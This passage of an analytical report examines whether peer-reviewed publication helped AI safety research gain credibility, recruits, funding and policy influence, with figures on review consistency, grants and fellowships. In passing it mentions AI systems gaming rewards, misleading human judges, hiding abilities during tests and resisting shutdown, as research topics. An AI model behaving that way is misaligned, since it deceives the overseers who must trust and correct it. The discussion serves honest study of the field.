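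Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later as a rough check on whether the committees were right. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations. This is partly to be expected, since accepted papers have similar scores, and citations are a poor measure of quality anyway. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, including 427 that had appeared at other venues. Scores in this group correlated weakly but positively with citations, and the most cited paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. So acceptance is decent evidence that a paper isn't bad, but much weaker evidence that it is important.

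### Competent authors and real dangers

The 2014 NeurIPS instructions, which Cortes and Lawrence reprint, asked reviewers to judge papers on quality, clarity, originality and significance. Quality meant technical soundness and whether theory or experiments supported the paper's claims. Significance mostly meant whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them. By 2021 the review form also had a compulsory box on whether the authors had dealt adequately with the limitations and possible social harms of their work. In neither year did reviewers have to give an opinion on whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The technical check was also limited, because both forms let reviewers say they were fairly confident in a verdict without having checked the mathematics carefully.

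*Safely Interruptible Agents*, the paper on off switches, shows why this matters. A reviewer can check its proof that Q-learning copes with interruptions, and the proof is equally correct whether or not any future machine will resist being switched off. Bayes' rule applies to the danger just as it does to the quality of a paper:

odds that the danger is real, after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted | real) / P(accepted | not real)

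If a paper is equally likely to be accepted whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who put the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 9 before the paper came out should keep them there afterwards, and another twenty papers of the same kind shouldn't change that.

A paper's chance of acceptance can depend on whether advanced AI is dangerous if its result bears on that danger. OpenAI's simulated hand, which only appeared to hold the ball, is a small piece of evidence that training can reward a system for misleading its judges. Suppose researchers submit a paper reporting a more general effect, which has a 60 per cent chance of being genuine if advanced AI is dangerous and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. Reviewers accept the paper 60 per cent of the time if the effect is genuine and 10 per cent of the time if it is a mistake. The chance of acceptance is then 40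 per cent if AI is dangerous and 25 per cent if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so acceptance raises a 10 per cent probability of danger to about 15 per cent. Certainty that the effect is genuine would raise it to 18 per cent. Acceptance is evidence of danger here only because it makes the result more believable.

Acceptance is better evidence about the authors. It shows that they can pose a problem that specialists recognise, use the field's methods, and defend their claims against criticism. Several accepted papers are more convincing than one because they are less likely to be the result of luck, although an outsider would also want to know how many the authors had submitted. Acceptance answers an objection from around 2015 that the people worried about AI did not understand machine learning. It also gives evidence to funders who judge researchers by their standing in the field.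 But reviewers assess only the authors' competence at training neural networks, which is different from competence at forecasting what those networks will do to civilisation.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that machine learning rewards good average performance, while a safety claim needs evidence that dangerous behavior is absent even in the worst case. A method that works 99.9 per cent of the time may look excellent to a reviewer, but the catastrophe could be in the other 0.1 per cent. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in substance and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even a well-reviewed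 paper on a safety method may leave open whether the method is safe enough to rely on.

### Reviewing in 2025 and 2026

The conferences are much larger than when the credibility rationale took shape. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the chairs accepted 24.5 per cent of the 2025 submissions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that ICML 2026 accepted 26.6 per cent of 24,661 submissions. The chairs of ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4 per cent of 19,525. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 main-track papers at this year's conference, about 19 times as many as in 2014.

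Acceptance is therefore much less rare, but it remains informative as long as reviewers can tell strong work from weak. The NeurIPS chairs warned that growth makes this harder, because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and new topics appear before there are enough experts to judge them. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors already do much of the reviewing. Yet the available measurements show no clear decline. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public ICLR scores to simulate second committees for each year from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that they would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement,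 since it gave 21.9 per cent when tested against the 26.6 per cent measured at NeurIPS 2021.

Those data mostly predate the flood of AI-written text, which could weaken the signal even if reviewers are as good as before. Suppose AI makes weak papers so easy to write that the share of strong submissions falls from 25 to 10 per cent. With the same reviewers as in the worked example, the odds that an accepted paper is strong fall from 2:1 to 2:3, so most accepted papers are weak. The acceptance rate would also fall, to 15 per cent. It hasn't, which is mildly reassuring, but conferences may accept about a quarter of submissions out of habit.

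ICLR's chairs found many submissions citing publications that do not exist, a common fault of AI-written text. They rejected every paper with a confirmed case, after at least three people had checked it. Removing this careless work makes acceptance a slightly stronger signal, although invented references are among the easier faults to catch.

AI-written reviews are more worrying. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis that classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21 per cent, as AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) classes a further 39 per cent as partly AI-written or AI-edited. The first paper also reports that AI reviewers have less varied perspectives than human ones, so two AI reviews of a paper may be closer to one independent opinion than to two. If both committees in a future consistency experiment relied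 on similar AI systems, they would probably agree more often, including when they were wrong. Acceptance could then become less informative even though measured disagreement fell.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of reviewers' AI use at ICML 2026. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a rule that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing prose, but not for judging the work. The acceptance rates were almost the same, 27.0 per cent under the ban and 26.5 per cent under the looser rule. This suggests that modest assistance does little harm, but different papers might have got in under each rule. Some reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5 per cent of the others admitted a use that their rule forbade.

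Some of the trouble is unrelated to AI. NeurIPS has rules against collusion because a few reviewers had bid deceptively for papers they wanted to review. During the ICLR 2026 discussions, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The chairs restored the earlier scores and put new people in charge of each paper. They found that scores then matched decisions about as closely as in previous years, so the lasting damage to acceptance as a signal that year may be small.

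Acceptance has become more valuable for computer science surveys and position papers, the latter of which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that both must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can post them there. The Decoder attributed the change to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. An outsider can now infer that a new computer science survey on arXiv has passed peer review. *Concrete Problems*, a survey and agenda, would probably fall under the rule today, though its authors could still put it on a blog.

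The conferences now also accept position papers, which the 2014 reviewing instructions had treated as lesser contributions. ICML's position track received 743 submissions in 2026, and NeurIPS (2026) required entries to its track to be substantially human-written, citing "an acute risk for the peer review system". An author can use such a track to argue outright that advanced AI threatens civilisation, and reviewers can't skip that claim as they could skip a sentence citing Bostrom. Their approval is some evidence that the argument is competent, but weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, because a track meant for debate can accept good papers on both sides.

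## Attracting researchers and money

A student choosing a thesis topic needs a supervisor, an income, a question that can become a paper, and some prospect of a job afterwards, but not proof that advanced AI is dangerous. A run of accepted papers is good evidence that the questions and the jobs exist, even if it is poor evidence about catastrophe. Peer review therefore has to establish less to help with recruitment than to bring the other expected benefits of credibility.

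In 2017 Dewey described the practical difficulty as a puzzle about "all these different chickens and eggs". A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where both can discuss which questions matter. Professors can't build a group without interested students, students rarely choose a subject that nobody will supervise, and the workshops depend on professors and students to organise them. A funder has to start somewhere, and if the credibility rationale is right, the process then feeds itself:

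1. A funder pays professors to host students who work on safety.
2. The students look for questions that leading conferences will accept, because they need publications to get jobs.
3. Their papers and workshops show the next students that the subject can support a career.
4. Some graduates become supervisors, and the subject's better standing attracts other funders, who pay for more students.

Whether this loop can outlive its first funder depends on how many students become supervisors. Suppose each professor trains eight students in safety, and a fraction *p* of them go on to train eight students of their own. The number of supervisors then changes by a factor of 8*p* each generation, which lasts at least as long as a doctorate. The number doubles if one student in four becomes a supervisor, but it shrinks by a fifth if only one in ten does, and the field then needs outside money or researchers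 from other subjects to survive. Papers at mainstream venues could help by making universities more willing to hire the graduates and by attracting researchers who never had a safety supervisor.

Dewey thought academic machine learning was the right place to recruit because people there already had the necessary skills. Open Philanthropy was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, because the subject didn't clearly belong to any academic discipline.

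### The 2015 competition

The grants competition that followed the Puerto Rico conference was the first large attempt to start a cycle in which money attracts researchers and their work attracts more money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Elon Musk's donation supplied about $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 when it became clear that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The grants funded teams at Berkeley and Oxford working on how machines could learn what people want, a Carnegie Mellon project on AI systems that explain their decisions, and studies of autonomous weapons and the economy, among other work.

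Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier call for proposals that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. Besides funding research, it wanted academics to think that applying had been a good use of their time, and it worried that rejecting talented people would put them off safety altogether.

The competition fell short in one respect, because deep learning, the approach behind nearly all of today's advanced systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several applicants complained to Open Philanthropy that such sums hardly justified the long application. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite having strong proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly why, though it had not been able to ask them. If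 so, the competition put off some of the researchers whose standing in the field would have helped it most.

Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Dewey, who had helped run the competition, had not studied the projects in depth, but he judged four particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

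There was some sign of the loop's last step, in which standing attracts other funders. A programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell then argued for putting language like the competition's into an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the competition had influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. The NSF example is stronger, but it owed more to the letter's famous signatures than to the papers, most of which did not yet exist.

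### Berkeley and Montreal

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under Russell. It hoped the centre would help curious researchers learn about safety and perhaps build careers in it, and would let people already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. It recommended the grant partly because it knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was more focused on the risks than Russell, and it thought he had a good reputation throughout the field.

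Unusually, Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast. It gave a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered reasonably good. If Open Philanthropy thought the two conditions independent and equally likely, it gave each about a 71 per cent chance (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, and most of Russell's money from other sources was already allocated, so the forecast partly assumed that more funding would arrive.

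Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the result. By March 2022 it had scored 743 of the 1,345 forecasts that were due across all its grants, and it planned to score many of the rest when grants came up for renewal. It did renew this grant in 2021, and the new commitment, as revised in 2024, was $11,955,246 over five years. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, since it more than doubled the grant, but that is not an independent measure of the centre's reputation.

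According to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), the centre's own researchers aimed most of their papers at the most selective mainstream conferences so that their approach would not stay confined to a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. They believed the papers had helped to make safety a respectable field. By then the centre had around 25 doctoral students, and six more had joined that autumn, a record. Berkeley's admissions committee had noticed more applicants naming the centre. Attendance at its annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, though the 2020 workshop was online and so much easier to attend.

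The clearest example is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a student at the centre. MIT hired him as an assistant professor after he gave a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI and the centre's approach to them. As far as the centre knew, no major university had previously hired anyone because of such a talk. A first-year student in 2020 could see from his appointment that writing a thesis on safety did not rule out an academic career.

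All this evidence comes from a progress report by people who depended on donations, and the applicants named the centre rather than its papers. Some may have come because of Russell's textbook, his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, or Berkeley's reputation. Still, students could join the centre only because it existed, and without publications it would have struggled to place its graduates.

The reasons for Open Philanthropy's grant to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila) had even more to do with people. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators and the rest for two McGill University professors, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan, but Open Philanthropy expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he followed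 that plan exactly, because many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his lab before moving to other universities or companies. Those who encountered safety problems in Montreal might continue working on them after they left.

Mila was already fairly well funded, and Bengio said he could use only another $400,000 a year for safety. So the grant did more to turn some of the lab's attention to a new subject than to enlarge the lab. The funder said it would probably not renew the grant in 2020 if half or more of the money was going to research it did not find promising. Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risk, though that does not mean the grant was responsible.

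### Judging MIRI without the usual credentials

MIRI had little standing in machine learning, so its funders could not simply rely on the field's opinion. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to evaluate that it arranged its own peer review. MIRI submitted five recent results on "agent foundations", its highly theoretical programme on how an ideal reasoning system should work. Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, advised Open Philanthropy on the review. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

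Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper, about theorem-proving software, impressed its outside reviewer, and it was the only one of the five that had appeared in a conference's proceedings. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time to.

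Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own assessment and the hope that MIRI would increase the supply and variety of technical people working on the risks.

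The next year Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year for three years, largely because of a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. The reviewer was interested in safety and was regarded as outstanding by one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its other advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. It had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

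This is good evidence that a reviewer's standing in the field can influence funding, but conference acceptance played no part. A large funder can choose its reviewers, ask them follow-up questions and weigh one enthusiast against several doubters, so it learns more than it would from a paper's acceptance at NIPS. Acceptance is more useful to smaller donors, who can't commission eight outside reviews. Some of MIRI's later funding also did not depend on machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, which a committee for supporting effective altruism organisations investigated.

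### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Until 2018, Open Philanthropy mostly supported students through their professors, but it then began to fund doctoral students directly. It chose the first seven fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and for their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year. The fellowship offered up to five years of support, with a $40,000 annual stipend on top of tuition and fees (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Students who already had funding could also apply if the mission and the community appealed to them.

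The table combines Open Philanthropy's figures for 2018 with those in its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) and its announcements of the classes of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The last column counts the fellows whose short biographies use "alignment" or a form of "align".

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost | Biographies mentioning alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1.2 million | 0 |
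| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2.3 million | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2.3 million | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.3 million | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1.8 million | 7 |

For 2021, Open Philanthropy reported a total of four fellows and $1 million but named five people. The table uses figures from Good Ventures, its partner foundation, because they match the five names. In 2022, according to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the fellows.

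Over five years the programme chose 41 students at a cost of about $9 million. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, and by 2021 there were about 80 for each place. Student interest was no longer scarce, though the fellowship's generosity may explain some of the applications.

### Where the students went

Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, named six people who finished at the Berkeley centre between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, when its researchers published 54 papers. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, named four more for the year to April 2023. Three of the ten became professors, at MIT, Oregon State and Carnegie Mellon, and three took university postdocs. Two joined DeepMind, one joined the self-driving car company Cruise, and one, Adam Gleave, went to FAR.ai, a new AI safety research company.

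Three professors out of ten would be enough to keep the loop growing in the earlier example, where the threshold was one in eight. But the sample is tiny, and Berkeley places its graduates unusually well in any subject. The new professors also have to keep working on safety and find students who want to do the same. Dorsa Sadigh, an earlier Berkeley student who became a professor at Stanford, is an encouraging example. Russell counted 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to the centre's goals. That count is generous, since it includes work on self-driving cars and robots that help disabled people, which many roboticists would do even if they never thought about catastrophe.

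Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a systematic account of what its fellows went on to do, and the best-known ones have done different kinds of work. Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risk. Ethan Perez, from the same class, went on to do safety research at Anthropic. Gleave was a fellow in 2022. Noam Brown, from the first class, joined OpenAI and helped develop its reasoning models. Aidan Gomez, from the 2019 class, co-founded Cohere, which builds and sells language models.

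It is also hard to know what the fellowship changed. Before receiving it, Brown had built the first AI system to beat top professionals at no-limit poker and had won a best paper award at NIPS. A programme that picks people with such records will have impressive alumni even if it has no effect on them.

### Other causes of growth

Safety research now has far more money than in 2015. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, more than five times the total for the 2015 competition, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. In 2017 Dewey was surprised that so few other funders had entered the field. The 2025 call pointed applicants to several other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and a British government institute. Open Philanthropy also reported seeing "many researchers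 switch into safety research" in the previous few years.

The papers came before this growth but did not necessarily cause it. Machine learning as a whole was expanding quickly, so a subject with a constant share of the field would have gained people and papers every year. The doubling of fellowship applications between 2019 and 2020 could partly reflect this expansion, or simply better publicity.

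The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 can't explain the Berkeley centre's growth before then, the rise in fellowship applications, or the centre's first government-funded workshop, which brought 51 people to Berkeley that October with NSF funding. The papers are more likely to have contributed to this growth than to the later growth, for which there are stronger explanations. Russell called ChatGPT a turning point that took the promise and dangers of AI "beyond hypothetical debate". Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement's rise from a niche in the 2020s to its members' work in leading AI companies and in policy discussions, after generative AI had become popular with the public.

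The companies also made safety research easier. In 2016 a student who wanted to study reward hacking had to build a toy world with a loophole in it. Topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call include whether language models pretend to share their developers' goals, hide dangerous abilities during tests, or trick the people who rate their answers. Students can run experiments on these questions with commercial models, and Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access. Publishable problems now come largely from the companies' products, rather than from imagined examples like the cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues used.

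Yet the companies' role overlaps with that of the published research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, some of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems* went on to found Anthropic, and DeepMind hired two of the ten people on Russell's lists. Graduates could show their published work to employers, and the companies offered an alternative to becoming professors. The papers do not account for every job at an AI company, but the companies might not have built the same safety teams without them.

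Training programmes outside universities are easier to separate from academic publishing because participants don't need a professor, a thesis or an accepted paper. An early example was MIRI's retraining project. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 for stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into work on AI risk, and MIRI expected the move to take three to six months. AI companies now recruit this way too. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that OpenAI was starting a five-month fellowship for outside safety researchers in September. Some applicants may have first learned about AI safety from a NeurIPS paper, but many will have learned about it from using a chatbot.

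### Recruits who do not share the concern

A field can grow quickly by adopting topics that people already want to work on, but the people it attracts may care about the topics and not about the danger. Suppose an odd-looking research agenda attracts ten people, nine of whom worry about catastrophe, while a version designed to suit mainstream reviewers attracts fifty, of whom fifteen do. The second version attracts more worried researchers, but their share falls from 90 to 30 per cent. The other thirty-five will review papers, supervise students and decide which problems are interesting. The field may drift towards work they would have done anyway, and the fifteen worried researchers may find it harder to publish anything else.

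In the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy had seen some proposals that seemed to be about safety only in name. The fellowship raised the same question about what counted as safety research. A member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Catherine, wrote that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". Another commenter replied that the case for funding them must then be quite different. A head count of safety researchers could therefore include all 41 fellows or only a minority of them.

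Gomez is the clearest example. When Open Philanthropy chose him in 2019, it described his research as finding ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters". Many people who fear catastrophe would regard larger networks as part of the problem, though his biography also mentioned an interest in the risks of machine learning applications. His selection fit the programme's rules. Open Philanthropy listed alignment topics only as examples and encouraged fellows to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable. It hoped that excellent researchers who thought seriously about AI's long-term effects would find important problems, including some its own staff had missed.

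The biographies suggest that the programme began with few self-described alignment researchers but later drew a larger share of them. Three of the first 30 fellows mentioned alignment, compared with seven of the eleven in 2022. Four of those seven had joint funding from the Future of Life Institute, which may have selected more strongly for concern about catastrophe, but three of the six fellows without that funding also mentioned alignment. Students may have become more interested in the problem, the funder may have become choosier, or the word may have become fashionable.

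Defenders of mainstream topics can also reply that some recruits come to share the concern after they arrive. If a fifth of the thirty-five unworried researchers in the example did so, the worried group would grow from fifteen to twenty-two. Russell describes people who followed something like this path. Rohin Shah switched from programming language theory to AI safety, joined the Berkeley centre in 2017 and later went to DeepMind. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who builds safe robots, became interested in the centre's mission when he took Russell's 2016 course on human-compatible AI. He later contributed ideas to a report on existential risk and became a professor at Princeton.

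These cases show that papers can help attract researchers, but not how often, and the centre had an incentive to report its successes. They also suggest that a paper alone may not be enough. Fisac took a course and then regularly attended the centre's seminars. The centre distinguished "intellectual recruitment" from "values-based community building", which was for people who were beginning to share its moral concerns. It also tried to be open about its motives in papers and talks. Just over half of the participants in its 2020 workshop said they had made significant changes to their work as a result, but the organisers had chosen them from the recommendations of earlier participants, so most were probably already sympathetic.

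Some disagreement inside the field may be useful. Campos and Schiff note a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", shaped by a small community with its own assumptions and ways of arguing. Researchers from outside that community are more likely to question those assumptions. If someone who doubted the danger finds in an experiment that a system deceives its supervisors, other doubters will have more reason to believe the result than if it had come from a researcher who expected it.

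## Earning the trust of policymakers

A funder who doubts a paper can commission a second opinion, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's work, and then follow its own judgment. An official drafting a rule for AI companies has less freedom, because they usually can't check a proof or rerun an experiment and may later have to defend the rule to ministers, lobbyists and judges. Officials therefore rely on recognised experts, advisory panels and literature they can cite. According to the credibility rationale, papers at mainstream venues help because officials can cite them and consult the people who wrote them.

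### From a paper to a rule

It takes four steps to get from a research result to a rule, and the chain can break at any of them:

1. Researchers publish a result. It may be correct and well reviewed but have no bearing on any decision that a government has to make.
2. Someone brings it to the government's attention through a workshop talk, a written submission or a seat on a panel. A good paper by an unknown author may never get this far.
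3. Advisers turn it into advice. They shorten it for readers without technical training and weigh it against what other experts have told them, so the researchers' original motive can easily drop out.
4. Ministers or legislators turn the advice into a rule. They may prefer to pay for more research, or they may lose an election first.

The White House's work on AI in 2016 shows the second and third steps in unusual detail. It co-hosted the workshops where, as Conn noticed, researchers insisted on short-term issues. It also asked the public for written comments and received 161, and MIRI published extracts from them. Alex Kozak of X, the research lab formerly called Google X, endorsed the five topics in *Concrete Problems* as "the right technical challenges" for people building real products. The institute run by Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, asked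 the government to support much the same work. It proposed four "shovel ready" topics: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and learning people's values. Its submission cited technical papers on each, including those on off switches and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Other respondents accepted the technical problems but not the larger worry. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", but wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science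 fiction and "high-school debate clubs".

An official who read all this could reasonably conclude that safety research was respectable but concern about catastrophe was not, and the government's report took roughly that position. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended that AI researchers and safety professionals work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, much as Smith had asked. The committee behind it gave superintelligence little weight in current policy because it thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not fears about it were justified.

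Amodei and colleagues had used a similar argument to make the subject publishable, writing that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. The argument works well for cheap measures that are worth taking anyway, such as funding research. But some measures, such as stopping a company from training a very powerful system, may be justified only if catastrophe is a real possibility. An official who has learned to value safety research for its ordinary benefits has no reason to consider those measures.

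### Showing that a safeguard is possible

One version of the policy argument partly avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't rely on papers to convince anyone that AI is dangerous. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Berkeley centre, argued that present-day technical research could help prevent extinction mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". He meant demands that would arise over the following 10 to 30 years. A governance demand is social or political pressure to make AI produce or avoid some large-scale effect on society. Examples are "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction".

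Researchers anticipate a demand by guessing what the public or governments will want and starting work on it early. They legitimise the demand by publishing solutions that show it can be met, which makes it easier for everyone to expect it to become a legal or professional standard. A company fulfils the demand by putting a solution into practice, which makes it harder for competitors to claim that the demand can't be met.

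Legislators and professional bodies usually adopt a standard only if it looks technically achievable. If the necessary method is ten years of research away, companies can claim, honestly or not, that critics are asking for the impossible. That claim is harder to defend if the method is one year away, and harder still if it already exists.

A simplified calculation shows how a paper could change an official's decision. Suppose a working safeguard would prevent $10 billion of harm if a certain danger is real, and a rule requiring the safeguard would waste $1 billion if it doesn't work. An official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real and a 30 per cent chance that the safeguard works. The expected benefit of the rule is 0.1 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $300 million, and the expected waste is 0.7 × $1 billion, or $700 million, so the official rejects it. If a good paper raises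 the chance that the safeguard works to 80 per cent, the benefit rises to $800 million and the waste falls to $200 million. The official now has reason to support the rule without having changed their opinion of the danger. But if the official had put the chance of danger at only 1 per cent, the benefit after the paper would be $80 million, still less than the waste.

This use of papers suits peer review better than most, because reviewers are much better at checking whether a method works in an experiment than at judging whether AI threatens civilisation. Even so, a method that works in one laboratory may be unfit to write into law. Few alignment papers cite an independent check of their central claim. Navaie's pilot study had a small sample, but even its upper estimate of the share that do is about 28 per cent. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were,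 even to make a demand look more legitimate, because doing so would make such claims less trustworthy in general.

Critch's argument also favours different research from what the credibility rationale had encouraged. He scored research areas out of ten for how much they helped to prevent extinction, and described the scores as entirely subjective. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI systems, got eight, fairness six, and work on side effects four. Preference learning, the subject of the 2017 paper on backflips, got one. So did robustness to unfamiliar conditions, which *Concrete Problems* called distributional shift. Critch also thought robustness was unlikely ever to be neglected, since companies need reliable products.

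That last score looks harsh in hindsight. Once developers had used human preferences to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, they could hardly tell a government that this was impossible. The training is far from reliable, but it is a fairly good example of how technical work can make a demand reasonable.

### Guarding against premature rules

Other proponents wanted credible researchers to discourage regulation, at least for a while. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He thought current systems posed few risks and did a lot of good, and that rules might slow their development or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that his own gr
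ants could lead to such regulation, because people paid to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

But he also thought that publicity, some of it exaggerated, had already created a risk of premature regulation, so keeping quiet would not remove it. He was interested in supporting institutions that could provide credible public analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against acting.

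Researchers known for worrying about catastrophe might be unusually persuasive when they tell an official that a particular rule would do no good, because they have an obvious motive to support it. The official would learn less from the same objection by the Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses and would be expected to play down the danger whatever the facts were. This only works if the official knows the researcher to be competent and honest, and published work can help with that.

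It is hard to know when to change the advice. Karnofsky thought regulation was premature in 2016, but he also saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. The White House report described human-level AI over the same period as "very unlikely". Officials who heard only that regulation was premature, and who thought the reason for it was decades away, would have had little cause to prepare for the advice to change. Companies could also quote the old advice long after the people who gave it had abandoned it.

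The two versions are compatible if researchers develop safeguards first and call for rules later, but researchers do not control the order. A paper that shows a safeguard is feasible removes an excuse for not requiring it, even if its authors think a rule would be premature.

### What governments cited

If conference acceptance earned officials' trust, the documents they wrote should show it. The White House report does show the influence of safety research, but officials did not wait for a conference to review that research. Several speakers at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control mentioned *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei spoke there himself. The workshop took place in the month the preprint appeared. In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council cited the preprint and reproduced its descriptions of all five problems, including the cleaning robot example.

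Their summary shows how much can be lost at the third step. After quoting the five problems, they described the overall challenge as giving machines "common sense". That description fits a robot that puts a wet mop on an electrical outlet, but it fits reward hacking less well, since a system that cheats may understand what its designers wanted.

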